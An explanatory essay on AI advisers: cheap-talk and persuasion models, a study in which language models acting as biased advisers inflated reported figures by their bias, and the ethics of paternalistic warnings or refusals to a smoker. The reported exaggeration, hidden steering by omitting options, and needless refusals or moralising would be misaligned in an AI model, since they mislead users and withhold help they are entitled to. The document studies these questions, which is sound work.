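Suppose the user believes any figure the assistant gives. When the right amount is $50,000, the assistant will say $60,000 and she will buy too much. If she subtracts $10,000 from every figure to correct for this, the assistant can get the same result by saying $70,000. However much she subtracts, the assistant does better by exaggerating a little more, so exact figures stop being informative once each side anticipates the other.

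But the assistant can't exaggerate a little if it says only "low" or "high". Suppose she takes "low" to mean less than $30,000 and buys $15,000 of cover, the middle of that range. She takes "high" to mean more than $30,000 and buys $65,000. If the right amount is $20,000, the assistant is aiming for $30,000. Saying "low" leaves her $15,000 short of that and saying "high" would put her $35,000 over, so the assistant truthfully says "low".

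The dividing line *t* has to be in the right place. An assistant that finds the right amount exactly on the line must do equally well with either message, so its own ideal, *t* + 0.1, must be halfway between the two actions, *t*/2 and (1 + *t*)/2:

*t* + 0.1 = (1 + 2*t*)/4

*t* = 0.3

If she expected the line to be at $50,000, the assistant would say "high" whenever the right amount was above $40,000, so she would have to revise what she took "high" to mean. Even with the line at $30,000, the assistant sometimes says "high" when "low" would be better for her. It does so when the right amount is $35,000, for example, although $15,000 of cover would then suit her better than $65,000.

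The average squared error within a range of length ℓ is ℓ²/12, so the user's expected loss is

0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 = 0.37/12, or about 0.031.

Without advice, she would buy $50,000 of cover and her loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The square roots of these losses correspond to typical errors of about $17,600 with the advice and $28,900 without it.

The same reasoning shows that each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With *b* at 0.1, three ranges would have lengths of *x*, *x* + 0.4 and *x* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if *x* is zero. In general, *N* ranges are possible only if *N*(*N* − 1) is less than 1/(2*b*). When *b* is 0.25 or more, even two ranges are impossible and the advice conveys nothing.

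Crawford and Sobel prove that, under fairly general assumptions, an adviser of this kind can in effect report only which range the state is in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the original proof but confirmed the theorem. Useless advice is always a possible outcome, because a user who ignores every message gives the adviser no reason to make its messages informative. Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, both sides prefer the outcome with the most ranges before the adviser learns the state.

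The adviser gains nothing from being vague. In the insurance example, its expected loss is the user's 0.031 plus *b*², or 0.041. If it could tell her the exact amount and be believed, it would lose only 0.01 and she would lose nothing. Both lose more because it cannot show that it isn't exaggerating.

### Letting the adviser decide

The user could also let the assistant choose the cover for her. It would always choose $10,000 too much, so she would lose *b*², or 0.01. That is about a third of what she loses when she hears its advice and decides for herself. She loses less because the assistant's choice uses everything it knows. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) studies the general comparison between these two arrangements.

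| Conflict (*b*) | Ranges the adviser can report | User's loss if she decides after hearing advice | User's loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Handing over the decision is better until *b* reaches about 0.289, where *b*² equals the loss from having no advice. More generally, Dessein finds that a person should delegate to a better-informed adviser rather than ask for advice, as long as the conflict isn't too large compared with her own uncertainty. Suppose the user knows that the right amount is between $40,000 and $60,000. If she chooses $50,000, her average loss is only 0.003, so she shouldn't let the assistant decide and add its $10,000. Its advice is also useless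 to her, because the conflict is now half as large as her range of uncertainty.

A user who takes the assistant's figure at face value has in effect let it decide. She loses 0.01, which in this example is less than a wary user loses. But if the conflict were large, with a *b* of 0.4 for example, she would lose 0.16, almost twice as much as with no advice. Real advisers often can't tell which kind of user they are talking to. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) models a financial adviser who is uncertain how shrewdly an investor will interpret what he says.

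Delegation works only if the user doesn't take the decision back. If the assistant picked $60,000, she could work out that $50,000 was right and would want to reduce the cover. An assistant that expected her to do this would pick a higher figure, and they would be back where they started. Dessein finds that even keeping a veto usually leaves the person who delegates worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. A limit that she sets in advance is different. If she lets the assistant choose any amount up to $90,000, her loss falls slightly, from 0.010 to 0.0087. (The previous example of a limit, on laptop prices, showed how an adviser can defeat one by hiding options.)

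Several changes to the model weaken the case for handing over the decision. One is to limit the user to saying yes or no. *Accept or Reject* finds that if such a user has no information of her own, hearing informative advice leads to the same outcome as delegating. Suppose a job offer is equally likely to be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her, compared with staying where she is. A recruiter's AI assistant knows the value but is set up to count an extra 0.2 whenever she accepts, so it recommends every job worth more than −0.2. The jobs it recommends are worth 0.4 on average and the others −0.6, so she should follow the advice each time, which gives the same result as letting the assistant decide. Her average gain is 0.24, compared with 0.25 from an unbiased adviser, because the bias leads her to accept a job worse than staying 10% of the time.

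A go-between can also help. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears a junior official's reports through a senior one. If the two officials are biased in opposite directions, the senior one's filtering can make it easier for the junior one to be truthful. For some levels of conflict, the minister does better with this arrangement than by delegating.

The comparison also takes the adviser's knowledge as given. Deimen and Szalay (2016), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, let an expert choose how much to learn about his own interests and about the decision-maker's. He learns only what matters to him if he will make the decision himself, but if he has to persuade the decision-maker, he also learns what matters to her, because otherwise she has little reason to listen. On the other hand, Deimen and Szalay (2024) study a model where the two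 sides disagree more the further the action has to move. They find that making extreme states more likely reduces the value of advice more than it reduces the value of delegating, while spreading all the states further apart doesn't change which is better.

In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Pei (2015) finds that an adviser that must spend resources to gather information passes on everything it learns, because it has no reason to spend them on details it couldn't credibly report. The user still gets coarse advice if the adviser chose not to gather more detail.

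### When the user can check

If the user can verify the assistant's evidence, much of the problem disappears. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which an adviser can withhold information but not lie, an approach that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981. Suppose the assistant can either show the user the repair bills or say nothing, and the user knows it has them. She can decide to buy no cover if it says nothing. When the right amount is $50,000, the assistant wants her to buy $60,000. She buys $50,000 if it shows her the bills and nothing if it stays silent, so it shows them. It would do the same for any amount above zero, so she always learns the right amount.

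This works because she knows that the assistant has the bills and which way it is biased, so she can interpret silence in the way that is worst for the insurer. If the assistant might have no records for houses like hers, silence would reveal less, and the assistant could sometimes use it to hide records that are unfavorable to the insurer.

### An adviser that commits in advance

An adviser may also be able to commit, before it learns the facts, to a rule for what it will disclose. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes how much such an adviser can influence someone who knows the rule and reasons perfectly.

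In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which tests to order, and must by law report the full result. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% if the investigation always reveals the truth.

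The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When it points to guilt, the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

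The investigation benefits the prosecutor but not the judge, even though all the reports she receives are true. She decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, by convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would also have been right in 70 cases if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence.

In the insurance example, by contrast, commitment would help the user as much as possible. The assistant's loss is always the user's loss plus *b*², so if it could bind itself in advance, it would choose to reveal the exact amount every time. The examples differ because the advisers want different things. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an adviser does best by disclosing everything if it always gains on average when the user's beliefs become more spread out, and by disclosing nothing if it always loses. They also find that an adviser may disclose less when its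 preferences are closer to the user's, which does not happen in Sobel and Crawford's standard example.

Few advisers can bind themselves completely. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies reports that are produced by the announced rule only with some probability, and otherwise contain whatever the person in charge wants. Suppose the prosecutor can sometimes replace the result of the investigation with a finding of guilt, and the judge can't tell when he has. By announcing a more accurate investigation, he can still get his 60% conviction rate, as long as the chance that a report is genuine is at least four in seven, or about 57%. Below that, a finding of guilt is never convincing enough, so the judge convicts nobody. An AI company that publishes rules about what its adviser will disclose has a similar reason to let outsiders check that the adviser follows them.

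### Language models in the cheap-talk game

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had language models play the adviser in Sobel and Crawford's game. The researchers chose this cheap-talk game over Kamenica and Gentzkow's model because a language model usually answers after seeing the facts and cannot bind itself to a rule that others can verify. Each prompt gave the model the state, the value of *b* and its own payoff rule, and asked for one short message to the user. A statistical program took the user's place and learned from the recorded messages which state each one tended to indicate.

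The researchers tested eight models, from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to newer reasoning models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in 39,569 calls. They measured how much the messages revealed about the state on a scale from 0, for no information, to 1, for enough to identify the state to within a twentieth of the range.

| Conflict (*b*) | Most that the theory allows | Average for the models |
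|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

These averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its replies. The other models disclosed less as the conflict grew, as the theory predicts, but always far more than it allows. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite a 2006 laboratory test in which Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang found that human advisers also disclosed more than the theory allows.

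The models revealed a lot, but they were not always honest. They reported the state exactly when there was no conflict, but usually added *b* to it when there was. When *b* was 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of ω + *b*. In the insurance example, a model that behaved this way would say "$60,000" when the right amount was $50,000. Telling the models that honesty was important, or telling them to maximise their own payoff, made almost no difference.

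The statistical program learned to subtract *b*, so it recovered the state almost perfectly. A user who believed the messages would have bought $10,000 too much. Adding *b* is the best strategy against someone who believes every number, so the results are at least as consistent with an adviser that expects the user to trust it as with an honest one. The messages were mostly bare numbers, so it is also unclear whether a model that wrote "0.6" was making a false claim about the state or recommending an action that served its own goal.

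The models were also no worse off for disclosing so much. When the program receiving the advice subtracts the bias, an adviser that reveals the state loses only *b*², which is less than it would lose by being vague. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the next step is to test models in settings where an adviser does better by being vague.

Some of the models could produce the vague messages when prompted. When the researchers told them how many ranges the theory allows, the four reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the value of *b*. The other four almost never did. The reasoning models' success may reflect memory rather than calculation, since the formula is standard and probably appears in the training data. When the researchers instead told the models that there were more ranges than the theory allows,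 only Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number with any regularity, and it named a range from the true solution in 9% to 35% of messages.

The researchers' original program misread the messages in these later tests. For example, it treated "Interval 7" as the number 7, so models that had found the right ranges appeared to have conveyed very little. The researchers found the error by checking the text of the messages and report both sets of results. The main finding, that models add *b* to the state, can be seen in the numbers the models wrote.

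Deployed assistants differ from the adviser in this game, whose bias is a given number. A shopping assistant's bias may come from hidden instructions, or from training that rewarded sales or long conversations, and the model may be unable to report it. The user doesn't know the size of the bias, so she can't subtract it. If she thinks it equally likely that the insurer's assistant adds nothing or adds $20,000, the best she can do is subtract $10,000, and she will be wrong by $10,000 either way. A real assistant also writes sentences rather than single numbers, so it can leave out an option or stress one risk over another without stating anything false. A fixed *b* describes sycophancy poorly, because the direction of that bias depends on what the user already believes.

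### When the user also asks her own AI

A user who distrusts an adviser can ask another one. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies how an adviser should respond when a client may also consult a personal AI, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and the adviser can predict the AI's advice. The client averages her initial estimate with the advice she gets, giving more weight to sources she trusts more. The adviser wants her decision to be as close as possible to a target, which may be the truth or whatever suits the adviser.

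Suppose an honest insurance broker knows that $60,000 of cover is right for a client, and the client already thinks so too. Her personal AI would recommend $40,000. If she doesn't consult it, she gives equal weight to her own estimate and the broker's. If she does, she gives half the weight to the AI's estimate and a quarter each to her own and the broker's.

- If she never consults the AI, the broker should say $60,000.
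- If she always consults it, he should say $100,000. Her average is then (60 + 100 + 2 × 40)/4 = 60, in thousands of dollars.
- If there is an even chance that she consults it, he should say $68,000. She then buys $64,000 of cover if she doesn't consult it and $52,000 if she does.

The broker's best recommendation is his target, plus a correction for the client's initial estimate (zero in this example), plus Δ times the gap between his target and the AI's figure, where

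Δ = (1 + 1/*r*) × *pt* / ((1 − *p*)(1 + *t*)² + *p*).

Here *p* is the chance that she consults the AI, *r* is the weight she gives the broker relative to her own estimate, and *t* is the weight she gives the AI relative to the broker and her own estimate combined. In the example, *r* and *t* are both 1, so Δ is 0.4 when *p* is one half. The broker exaggerates more as *p* rises. As *t* rises, he exaggerates more at first and then less, because when *t* is large, his advice has little effect if she consults the AI.

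His remaining error is zero if he knows whether she will consult the AI. In the example, it is greatest when the chance that she will is two thirds. The error also grows if she believes the AI knows things about her that the broker doesn't, because she then gives the AI's advice more weight. If he can predict only roughly what the AI will say, he should respond to his best guess, and the part he can't predict adds to his error.

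Even an adviser with no conflict of interest therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and this can harm the clients who trust him most. A client who consults nobody else buys $4,000 too much because the broker exaggerated to offset the advice of an AI she never used. In the model, she takes his figure as sincere. If she knew that he said $68,000 when he meant $60,000, she would discount it, and he would have to exaggerate further, as the insurer's assistant did. The model also limits him to one number, whereas in a conversation he could say that $60,000 is right and explain why an AI that hasn't seen the repair bills might suggest less.

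Liu and Sinchaisri tested parts of this in an online game that 69 participants played as part of a university course. Playing city managers, they made forecasts, such as how many applications a grant programme would receive, before and after seeing advice. The researchers had written the advice beforehand and labelled it as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI or a human expert. When participants saw advice from both AIs, they gave their own first estimate a weight of about 0.35 in their final forecasts, the city's system 0.37 and the personal AI 0.28.

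In some rounds, the city's system deliberately erred in the opposite direction from the personal AI, by the same amount. The average error in the final forecasts was 24.9 in these rounds, compared with 30.3 when the system's advice was unadjusted. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5, so the adjustment may have had no effect. The researchers also calculated the adjustment using the correct answer, which a real adviser might not know.

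In other rounds, participants could see the personal AI's advice only if they typed a code before time ran out. They got the advice in about half of the rounds with a four-character code and a quarter of those with a ten-character code. Across these ten rounds, 20 of the 69 participants never got the advice and three always did. An adviser who could tell these people apart could give his honest figure to clients who never consult an AI and exaggerate only to those who do, instead of settling on a compromise like the broker's $68,000.

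## When is well-informed advice paternalistic, and can it be justified?

The insurer's assistant steered its customers for the insurer's benefit. An adviser may also steer users because it thinks it knows what is good for them. Suppose a woman asks an AI system to help her choose a brand of cigarettes. The system knows that any brand is likely to shorten her life, and it may also have months of messages complaining about her cough. It could compare the brands with or without a warning, suggest nicotine patches instead, or refuse to help.

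### What counts as paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over a person against his will only to stop him from harming others, and that his own good is not a sufficient reason. Manski and Sheshinski (2023) quote Mill in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* and report that economists largely agreed with him until the early 2000s.

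Mill was objecting to compulsion. He thought that other people could still reason with the person or plead with him, and an adviser can do little more than that. Later definitions are broader. On Gerald Dworkin's, which philosophers often use, an act is paternalistic if it meets three conditions:

- It interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy.
- She has not consented to it.
- Whoever does it acts only because he believes that it will be good for her.

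A ban on smoking in restaurants is not paternalistic if its purpose is to protect the waiters. The insurer's assistant exaggerated to sell more cover, so it was not paternalistic either.

Mill himself allowed one kind of interference. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. *Soft* paternalists accept interference only in cases like this, where the person doesn't know what he is doing or isn't choosing freely. *Hard* paternalists would sometimes also stop a man who knew about the bridge and wanted to cross it anyway. (Economists often use "soft" differently, for any influence that leaves all of a person's options open.)

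Paternalism can also correct either how people pursue their goals or the goals themselves. Making a motorcyclist wear a helmet is *means paternalism* if he values safety more than the wind in his hair but has misjudged the risk. It is *ends paternalism* if he values the wind more.

Means paternalism can still be hard paternalism. Suppose a smoker wants above all to live to 90 and knows exactly what cigarettes do to her chances. Taking her cigarettes away would correct her means to that goal, but a soft paternalist could defend it only by arguing that her addiction makes her choice to smoke less than free.

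### Four replies to a smoker

Assume that the woman asking about cigarettes is an adult who can buy them legally and knows they are dangerous, and that nobody else breathes the smoke.

| Reply | Effect on her choice | Is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the brands | Helps her carry it out | No |
| Compare them and add a warning | Leaves it open, but raises a matter she didn't ask about | Disputed |
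| Suggest patches | Leaves it open if the adviser also answers her question | Yes, if the adviser hides the brands for her own good |
| Refuse | Withholds help, though she can look elsewhere | Yes, if the reason is her own good |

Merely comparing cigarette brands for a smoker can be bad advice. If she wants a "light" brand because she thinks it is safer, the adviser should tell her that it isn't, since people who smoke light cigarettes tend to inhale more deeply. This correction bears directly on her question and serves her stated aim, so it does not seem to interfere with anything.

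If the adviser answers a smoker's question about cigarettes and adds that nicotine patches might suit her better, she can ignore the suggestion. If it describes only patches, or pretends to know little about cigarettes, it interferes with her choice by controlling what she knows. If she is trying to quit, this interference is means paternalism. If she has thought about it and would rather have cigarettes than a longer life, the adviser is replacing her aims with its own.

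It isn't paternalistic for a company to refuse to help a user buy cigarettes because it doesn't want to promote tobacco, much as a shop might decide not to stock it. Refusing because cigarettes are bad for her is paternalistic, but the interference is weak as long as she can walk to a shop. It would be stronger if she bought everything through the AI.

### Can giving reasons be paternalistic?

George Tsai argued in 2014 that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of her ability to recognise or weigh the reasons that bear on her own good. This can convey that distrust, which is insulting, and it can intrude on a matter that is hers to decide. Tsai was challenging the assumption, held by many philosophers, that giving reasons cannot be paternalistic because it leaves the decision to the person and treats her as able to reason.

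The warning to the smoker fits this description well. She has seen a health warning on every packet, so an adviser that tells her smoking causes cancer isn't telling her anything new. The natural explanation is that it thinks she hasn't taken this in. Suppose instead that the adviser knows from an earlier conversation that she takes the contraceptive pill, and tells her that smoking while on the pill raises her risk of a stroke. She may well not know this, so mentioning it implies nothing about her judgement.

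Tsai's argument gives an adviser a reason to hold back, but other reasons can outweigh it. A doctor may be right to distrust a patient's judgement, and a warning that saves her life is better than silence, even if it insults her. The insult is harder to justify in the smoker's case, because the smoker has heard the warning thousands of times and it will probably have little effect.

Harter (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that giving someone reasons can be wrong. Harter takes Tsai to object that such persuasion undermines the value of the person's life, but argues that it is wrong because it goes against her will.

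The two explanations can lead to different verdicts. Suppose the smoker says, "Please don't start on my health." For Harter, a lecture is then wrong even if the adviser fully trusts her judgement. If she wouldn't mind a lecture, Harter's objection no longer applies, even if the adviser is condescending. An AI adviser can apply Harter's view more easily because it can go by what she has asked for instead of examining its own motives. Harter's view gives less guidance when she hasn't said what she wants.

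A different objection is that unrequested reasons can interfere with a person's inquiry. In a 2013 book defending *epistemic paternalism*, Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defines it as interfering with someone's inquiry without consulting her, for the sake of her own knowledge. Suppose the user with the job offer is listing the arguments for and against it herself, and asks what rents are like in the new city. If the adviser gives her the figures and then a complete case for staying where she is, she can no longer work out the answer without its influence, as she wanted to, even if the case is right and persuades her. The adviser could have given her the rents and offered to share its opinion whenever she wanted it.

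### What changes when the user asks for advice

A request for advice answers much of Tsai's complaint, because a user who asks what she should do has consented to hear reasons. In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall distinguishes two kinds of justification for persuasion that would otherwise be disrespectful. One kind outweighs the disrespect, but the persuader may still owe an apology. The other removes the disrespect altogether, and Marshall thinks fully informed, rational consent plausibly does this.

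But she has consented only to reasons that bear on what she asked, which was which brand to buy, not whether to smoke. The adviser has to judge how far her request extends, as a mechanic does when he is asked to replace a customer's wipers and notices that the brakes are failing. He should mention the brakes, because the customer probably doesn't know they are failing and would certainly want to. By the same test, the adviser should tell the smoker about the risk of a stroke but has little reason to tell her that smoking causes cancer, which she probably already knows.

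People hold some beliefs largely because those beliefs benefit them, for example by keeping them close to their friends, and they also take pride in having reasoned well. Marshall argues that anyone who tries to change such a belief, even with good reasons, must either ignore the benefit, which is insensitive; point it out, which is rude; or quietly work around it, which is manipulative.

Marshall is writing about politics, but some beliefs about health have the same features. A smoker may believe that she could stop whenever she liked, mainly because the belief is comforting. An adviser that recites relapse rates ignores the comfort she takes in the belief, and one that tells her she is fooling herself insults her. One that first praises her willpower to make the figures easier to accept is managing her reaction. If she has asked for an honest opinion of her chances, the adviser can give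 her the figures, and none of these approaches wrongs her much.

### What changes when the adviser is a machine

Tsai's argument is about what the persuader thinks of the other person, and a language model may not think anything of the user. If only a mind can distrust someone, a chatbot's warning may not be paternalistic in Tsai's sense. But the people who trained the model decided how often it should warn users, perhaps because they distrust them. The user may also feel insulted by a warning whether it comes from a person or a model.

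The more an adviser knows about a user, the more its unrequested advice can reveal a low opinion of her. Few smokers take offence at the warning on a cigarette packet, partly because everyone receives the same one, so it implies nothing about any particular smoker. If an adviser that knows a smoker well tells her, "You have tried to quit four times since March, so you should think about whether you really want these", its advice is more relevant than the standard warning but far more insulting.

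She can also tell a machine to stop more easily than she could tell her sister, because she has no relationship with it to protect. But her sister nags only one person, while an AI system that gives the same push to everyone who asks about cigarettes will push a great many people who have already made up their minds. Any mistake it makes about what is good for them will affect them all.

### The case for steering

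Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue that some steering is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some dish first, and people are more likely to take whatever comes first. In 2003, they proposed that whoever arranges the options should arrange them to help people, while leaving every option open, and called this *libertarian paternalism*. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, they wrote that such an influence, which they called a *nudge*, should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

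Like the cafeteria, which has to put some food first, an adviser has to mention some option first. The standard also gives an attractive answer about the smoker, which is that the adviser should mention patches first if she wants to quit and cigarettes first if she doesn't. The standard permits means paternalism but rules out ends paternalism.

Sunstein extended the idea to AI in 2024. He argued that consumers often lack information and give too little weight to the future, so their choices leave them worse off later. AI-powered *choice engines* could correct for this, for example by showing a car buyer each model's lifetime fuel cost. They could also recommend a car on the assumption that she would otherwise neglect that cost. Sunstein wants choice engines to leave people a lot of freedom, because people care about different things. He also warns that the engines may be biased themselves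 or serve the interests of whoever runs them.

"As judged by themselves" doesn't settle which of the smoker's judgements counts, since they may change over time. She may want a cigarette tonight, regret it tomorrow morning, and look back at 70 with either gratitude or anger. Sunstein accepted part of this objection in 2018. He said the standard works well when people have clear preferences beforehand, as when a navigation app helps a driver reach her chosen destination, and when people recognise that they have a problem with self-control. But sometimes a nudge shapes what people come to want, so they would be content with the result of either of two opposite nudges, and the standard doesn't favour one over the other. The woman deciding whether to have a child is in this position, because she would be glad of either life once she was living it.

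The economist Robert Sugden and his colleagues object more broadly that the standard presupposes a rational person trapped inside the real one, whose wishes the nudger can discover by subtracting the mistakes. Nobody has observed such a person. Manski and Sheshinski do assume that people have stable preferences, but they point out that choices reveal little about those preferences, especially when the person choosing may have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same difficulty.

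### Why evidence of error does not settle the matter

Evidence that people make mistakes seems to strengthen the case for steering them. In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Manski and Sheshinski show that such evidence isn't enough. They consider a planner who wants to make a population as well off as possible and can either limit people's options or leave them to choose. The loss from a policy is the total, over everyone and every option, of

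(utility of her best option − utility of this option) × (probability that she chooses this option).

A planner therefore has to know both how often people make each mistake and how much it harms them. Manski and Sheshinski complain that behavioural economists have done much more to show that mistakes happen than to measure the harm they do.

They illustrate this with a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to choose between responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. People chose very differently when the researchers described the same outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved. But every response saved 200 people on average, so someone who cared only about that average would have lost nothing by choosing either one.

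An example with two types of smokers shows how the two factors interact. In American surveys, about two thirds of adult smokers say they would like to quit. Suppose an adviser deals with 300 smokers, 200 of them reluctant and 100 contented. Judged by their own considered aims, the reluctant smokers would be better off with patches and the contented smokers with cigarettes.

| | Number | Value of patches | Value of cigarettes | Loss from choosing wrongly |
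|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant smokers | 200 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Contented smokers | 100 | 7 | 10 | 3 |

If the adviser could get everyone to use patches, the 100 contented smokers would lose 3 each, or 300 in total. Now suppose it leaves people alone and 60 of them, a fifth of the total, choose wrongly. If all 60 are reluctant smokers who buy cigarettes, the loss is 60 × 6 = 360, and steering everyone to patches would have been better. If all 60 are instead contented smokers who buy patches, perhaps because their families pressure them, the error rate is the same but the loss is 60 × 3 = 180, and leaving people alone is better.

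The answer also depends on preferences. Suppose that all 60 mistakes are by reluctant smokers, and that patches are worth 6 to a contented smoker instead of 7. Steering everyone to patches now loses 400, more than the 360 lost through mistakes, so the adviser should leave people alone.

Manski and Sheshinski also consider people who choose correctly with some probability α and otherwise choose without regard to their preferences. If these smokers toss a coin when they don't choose correctly, the loss from free choice is

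(1 − α) × ½ × (200 × 6 + 100 × 3) = 750(1 − α).

This is less than 300 if α is above 0.6. If α is zero, people's choices are unrelated to their preferences, and Manski and Sheshinski prove that assigning everyone the option that is best on average is then always at least as good as letting them choose.

An adviser can't make everyone use patches, but it can push people towards them. Each reluctant smoker who changes her mind gains 6 and each contented smoker who does loses 3, so the push helps overall if it misleads fewer than two contented smokers for every reluctant one it puts right. Manski and Sheshinski think nudges can't be evaluated in general, without details like these. The sums also assume that one person's loss of 6 is twice as bad as another person's loss of 3, but the kind of utilities used to advise a single person can't be compared between people.

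Testing each option on everyone may reveal little about how well people would do if they chose for themselves. Suppose a planner knows that patches would work for 60% of smokers who wanted to quit and nicotine gum for 50%, but not how much the two groups overlap. A 1997 result of Manski's implies that if the smokers chose for themselves, anywhere between 10% and 100% of them could succeed. At worst, everyone for whom only one product would work picks the other, so the only people who succeed are those for whom both would work, who may be as few as 10%. At best, everyone picks a product that works for them if either does, and all of them could succeed.

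Inaccurate beliefs are also a poor guide to how badly people choose. In their work on medicine, Manski and Sheshinski find that the quality of people's choices depends on how often their estimates of a risk fall on the wrong side of the threshold for acting. Suppose a woman should have preventive treatment if her risk of breast cancer is above 10%, and her true risk is 20%. She will choose correctly if she believes her risk is 60%, but wrongly if she believes it is 9%, even though 9% is much closer to the truth. She may also know things about her own risk that the official guidelines leave out.

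Manski and Sheshinski conclude that planners rarely know enough to find the best paternalistic policy, and that economists should treat planners as fallible too. An adviser that talks to one user at a time can ask her whether she wants to quit, which the planner cannot do. If she knows the answer and acts on it, the only loss to either type of smoker is the trouble of being asked. In the example, steering everyone to patches causes an average loss of 1 per smoker, so asking is better if it causes each of them a smaller loss than that. But a smoker who asked only for the cheapest menthol brand may find the question as intrusive as a warning, and the adviser should include that in its estimate of the loss from asking.

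### When an adviser may override a choice

Sometimes an adviser knows what the user wants and can see that she is about to make a mistake. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) sets out when the adviser may act on that knowledge. The paper builds on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's *capability approach*, which judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be. It represents a person's considered values, which describe the life she wants to lead, separately from her passing wants.

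In an example that they adapt from earlier work, two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown, but she is so absorbed in the conversation that she steps onto a downtown train. Her friend grabs her hand and drags her off. She is upset until he explains. London and Heidari think he was justified because he met four conditions:

- He knew what she would choose if she were thinking clearly and informed, given her own goals and values.
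- She was ignorant of a fact that would have changed her choice.
- He had no time to tell her.
- What he did to her was no worse than the mistake it prevented.

He would have failed the last condition if he had injured her or stopped the whole train. An intervention is unjustified if it fails any of the four conditions, for example because the adviser has misjudged her values or because she knows what she is doing.

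The condition about time rules out almost everything a conversational adviser might do beyond talking. The friend on the platform had a few seconds, but an adviser answering a question can include the missing fact in its answer. If the smoker doesn't know about the risk of a stroke, the adviser can tell her, so it has no justification for hiding the cigarettes. Explanations can fail, as Truong and colleagues argue, but an adviser that shares too little with the user to explain a fact will often also know too little about her values to act in her place.

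More surprisingly, these conditions don't justify overriding the reluctant smoker. London and Heidari describe following a passing desire against one's considered values as a breakdown in agency. She does this when she buys another packet, but she isn't ignorant of any fact, so the condition about ignorance isn't met.

She can give it permission in advance, however. London and Heidari give the example of someone who, before a night out, installs software that blocks his messages unless he solves a simple maths problem. He knows that when he is drunk he will want to send messages he would regret. They regard such systems as permissible because the user sets them up himself, against behaviour he expects, and within limits. (On Dworkin's definition, this isn't paternalism, because he consents to it.) Similarly, if the smoker tells her adviser on Sunday, "Try to talk me out of it if I ask you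 about cigarettes this month," then it can steer her on Thursday without disrespect. It should stop at the end of the month unless she asks it to continue.

In another of London and Heidari's examples, a man worried about an older relative buys a device that monitors her and reports back to him. He values her safety above her privacy, but she may value her privacy more, and the device then serves his idea of her good. If he gets her to accept it by controlling what she knows about it, London and Heidari count that as deception, which they consider wrong in itself. An adviser that led the smoker to patches by leaving cigarettes out of its answer would be deceiving the smoker as well as imposing its own idea of the smoker's good.

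They stress that none of this means developers should design AI systems to be paternalistic. A system is likely to overestimate how reliably it can judge someone's values, so a paternalistic one would often restrict people based on a mistaken idea of what is good for them.

### What developers tell their models to do

In its January 2026 constitution for its AI model Claude, Anthropic asks the model to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term well-being. If a user wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Anthropic thinks Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. Anthropic also counts needless warnings and unrequested moralising as faults.

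These instructions favour comparing the brands, with at most a brief mention of anything the smoker is unlikely to know. They leave Claude to judge when a warning is needless and which cases are exceptions to "generally". Anthropic also wants users to rely on Claude only in ways they would endorse on reflection. This standard is close to Thaler and Sunstein's and has the same difficulty, since Claude usually has to guess what a user would endorse.

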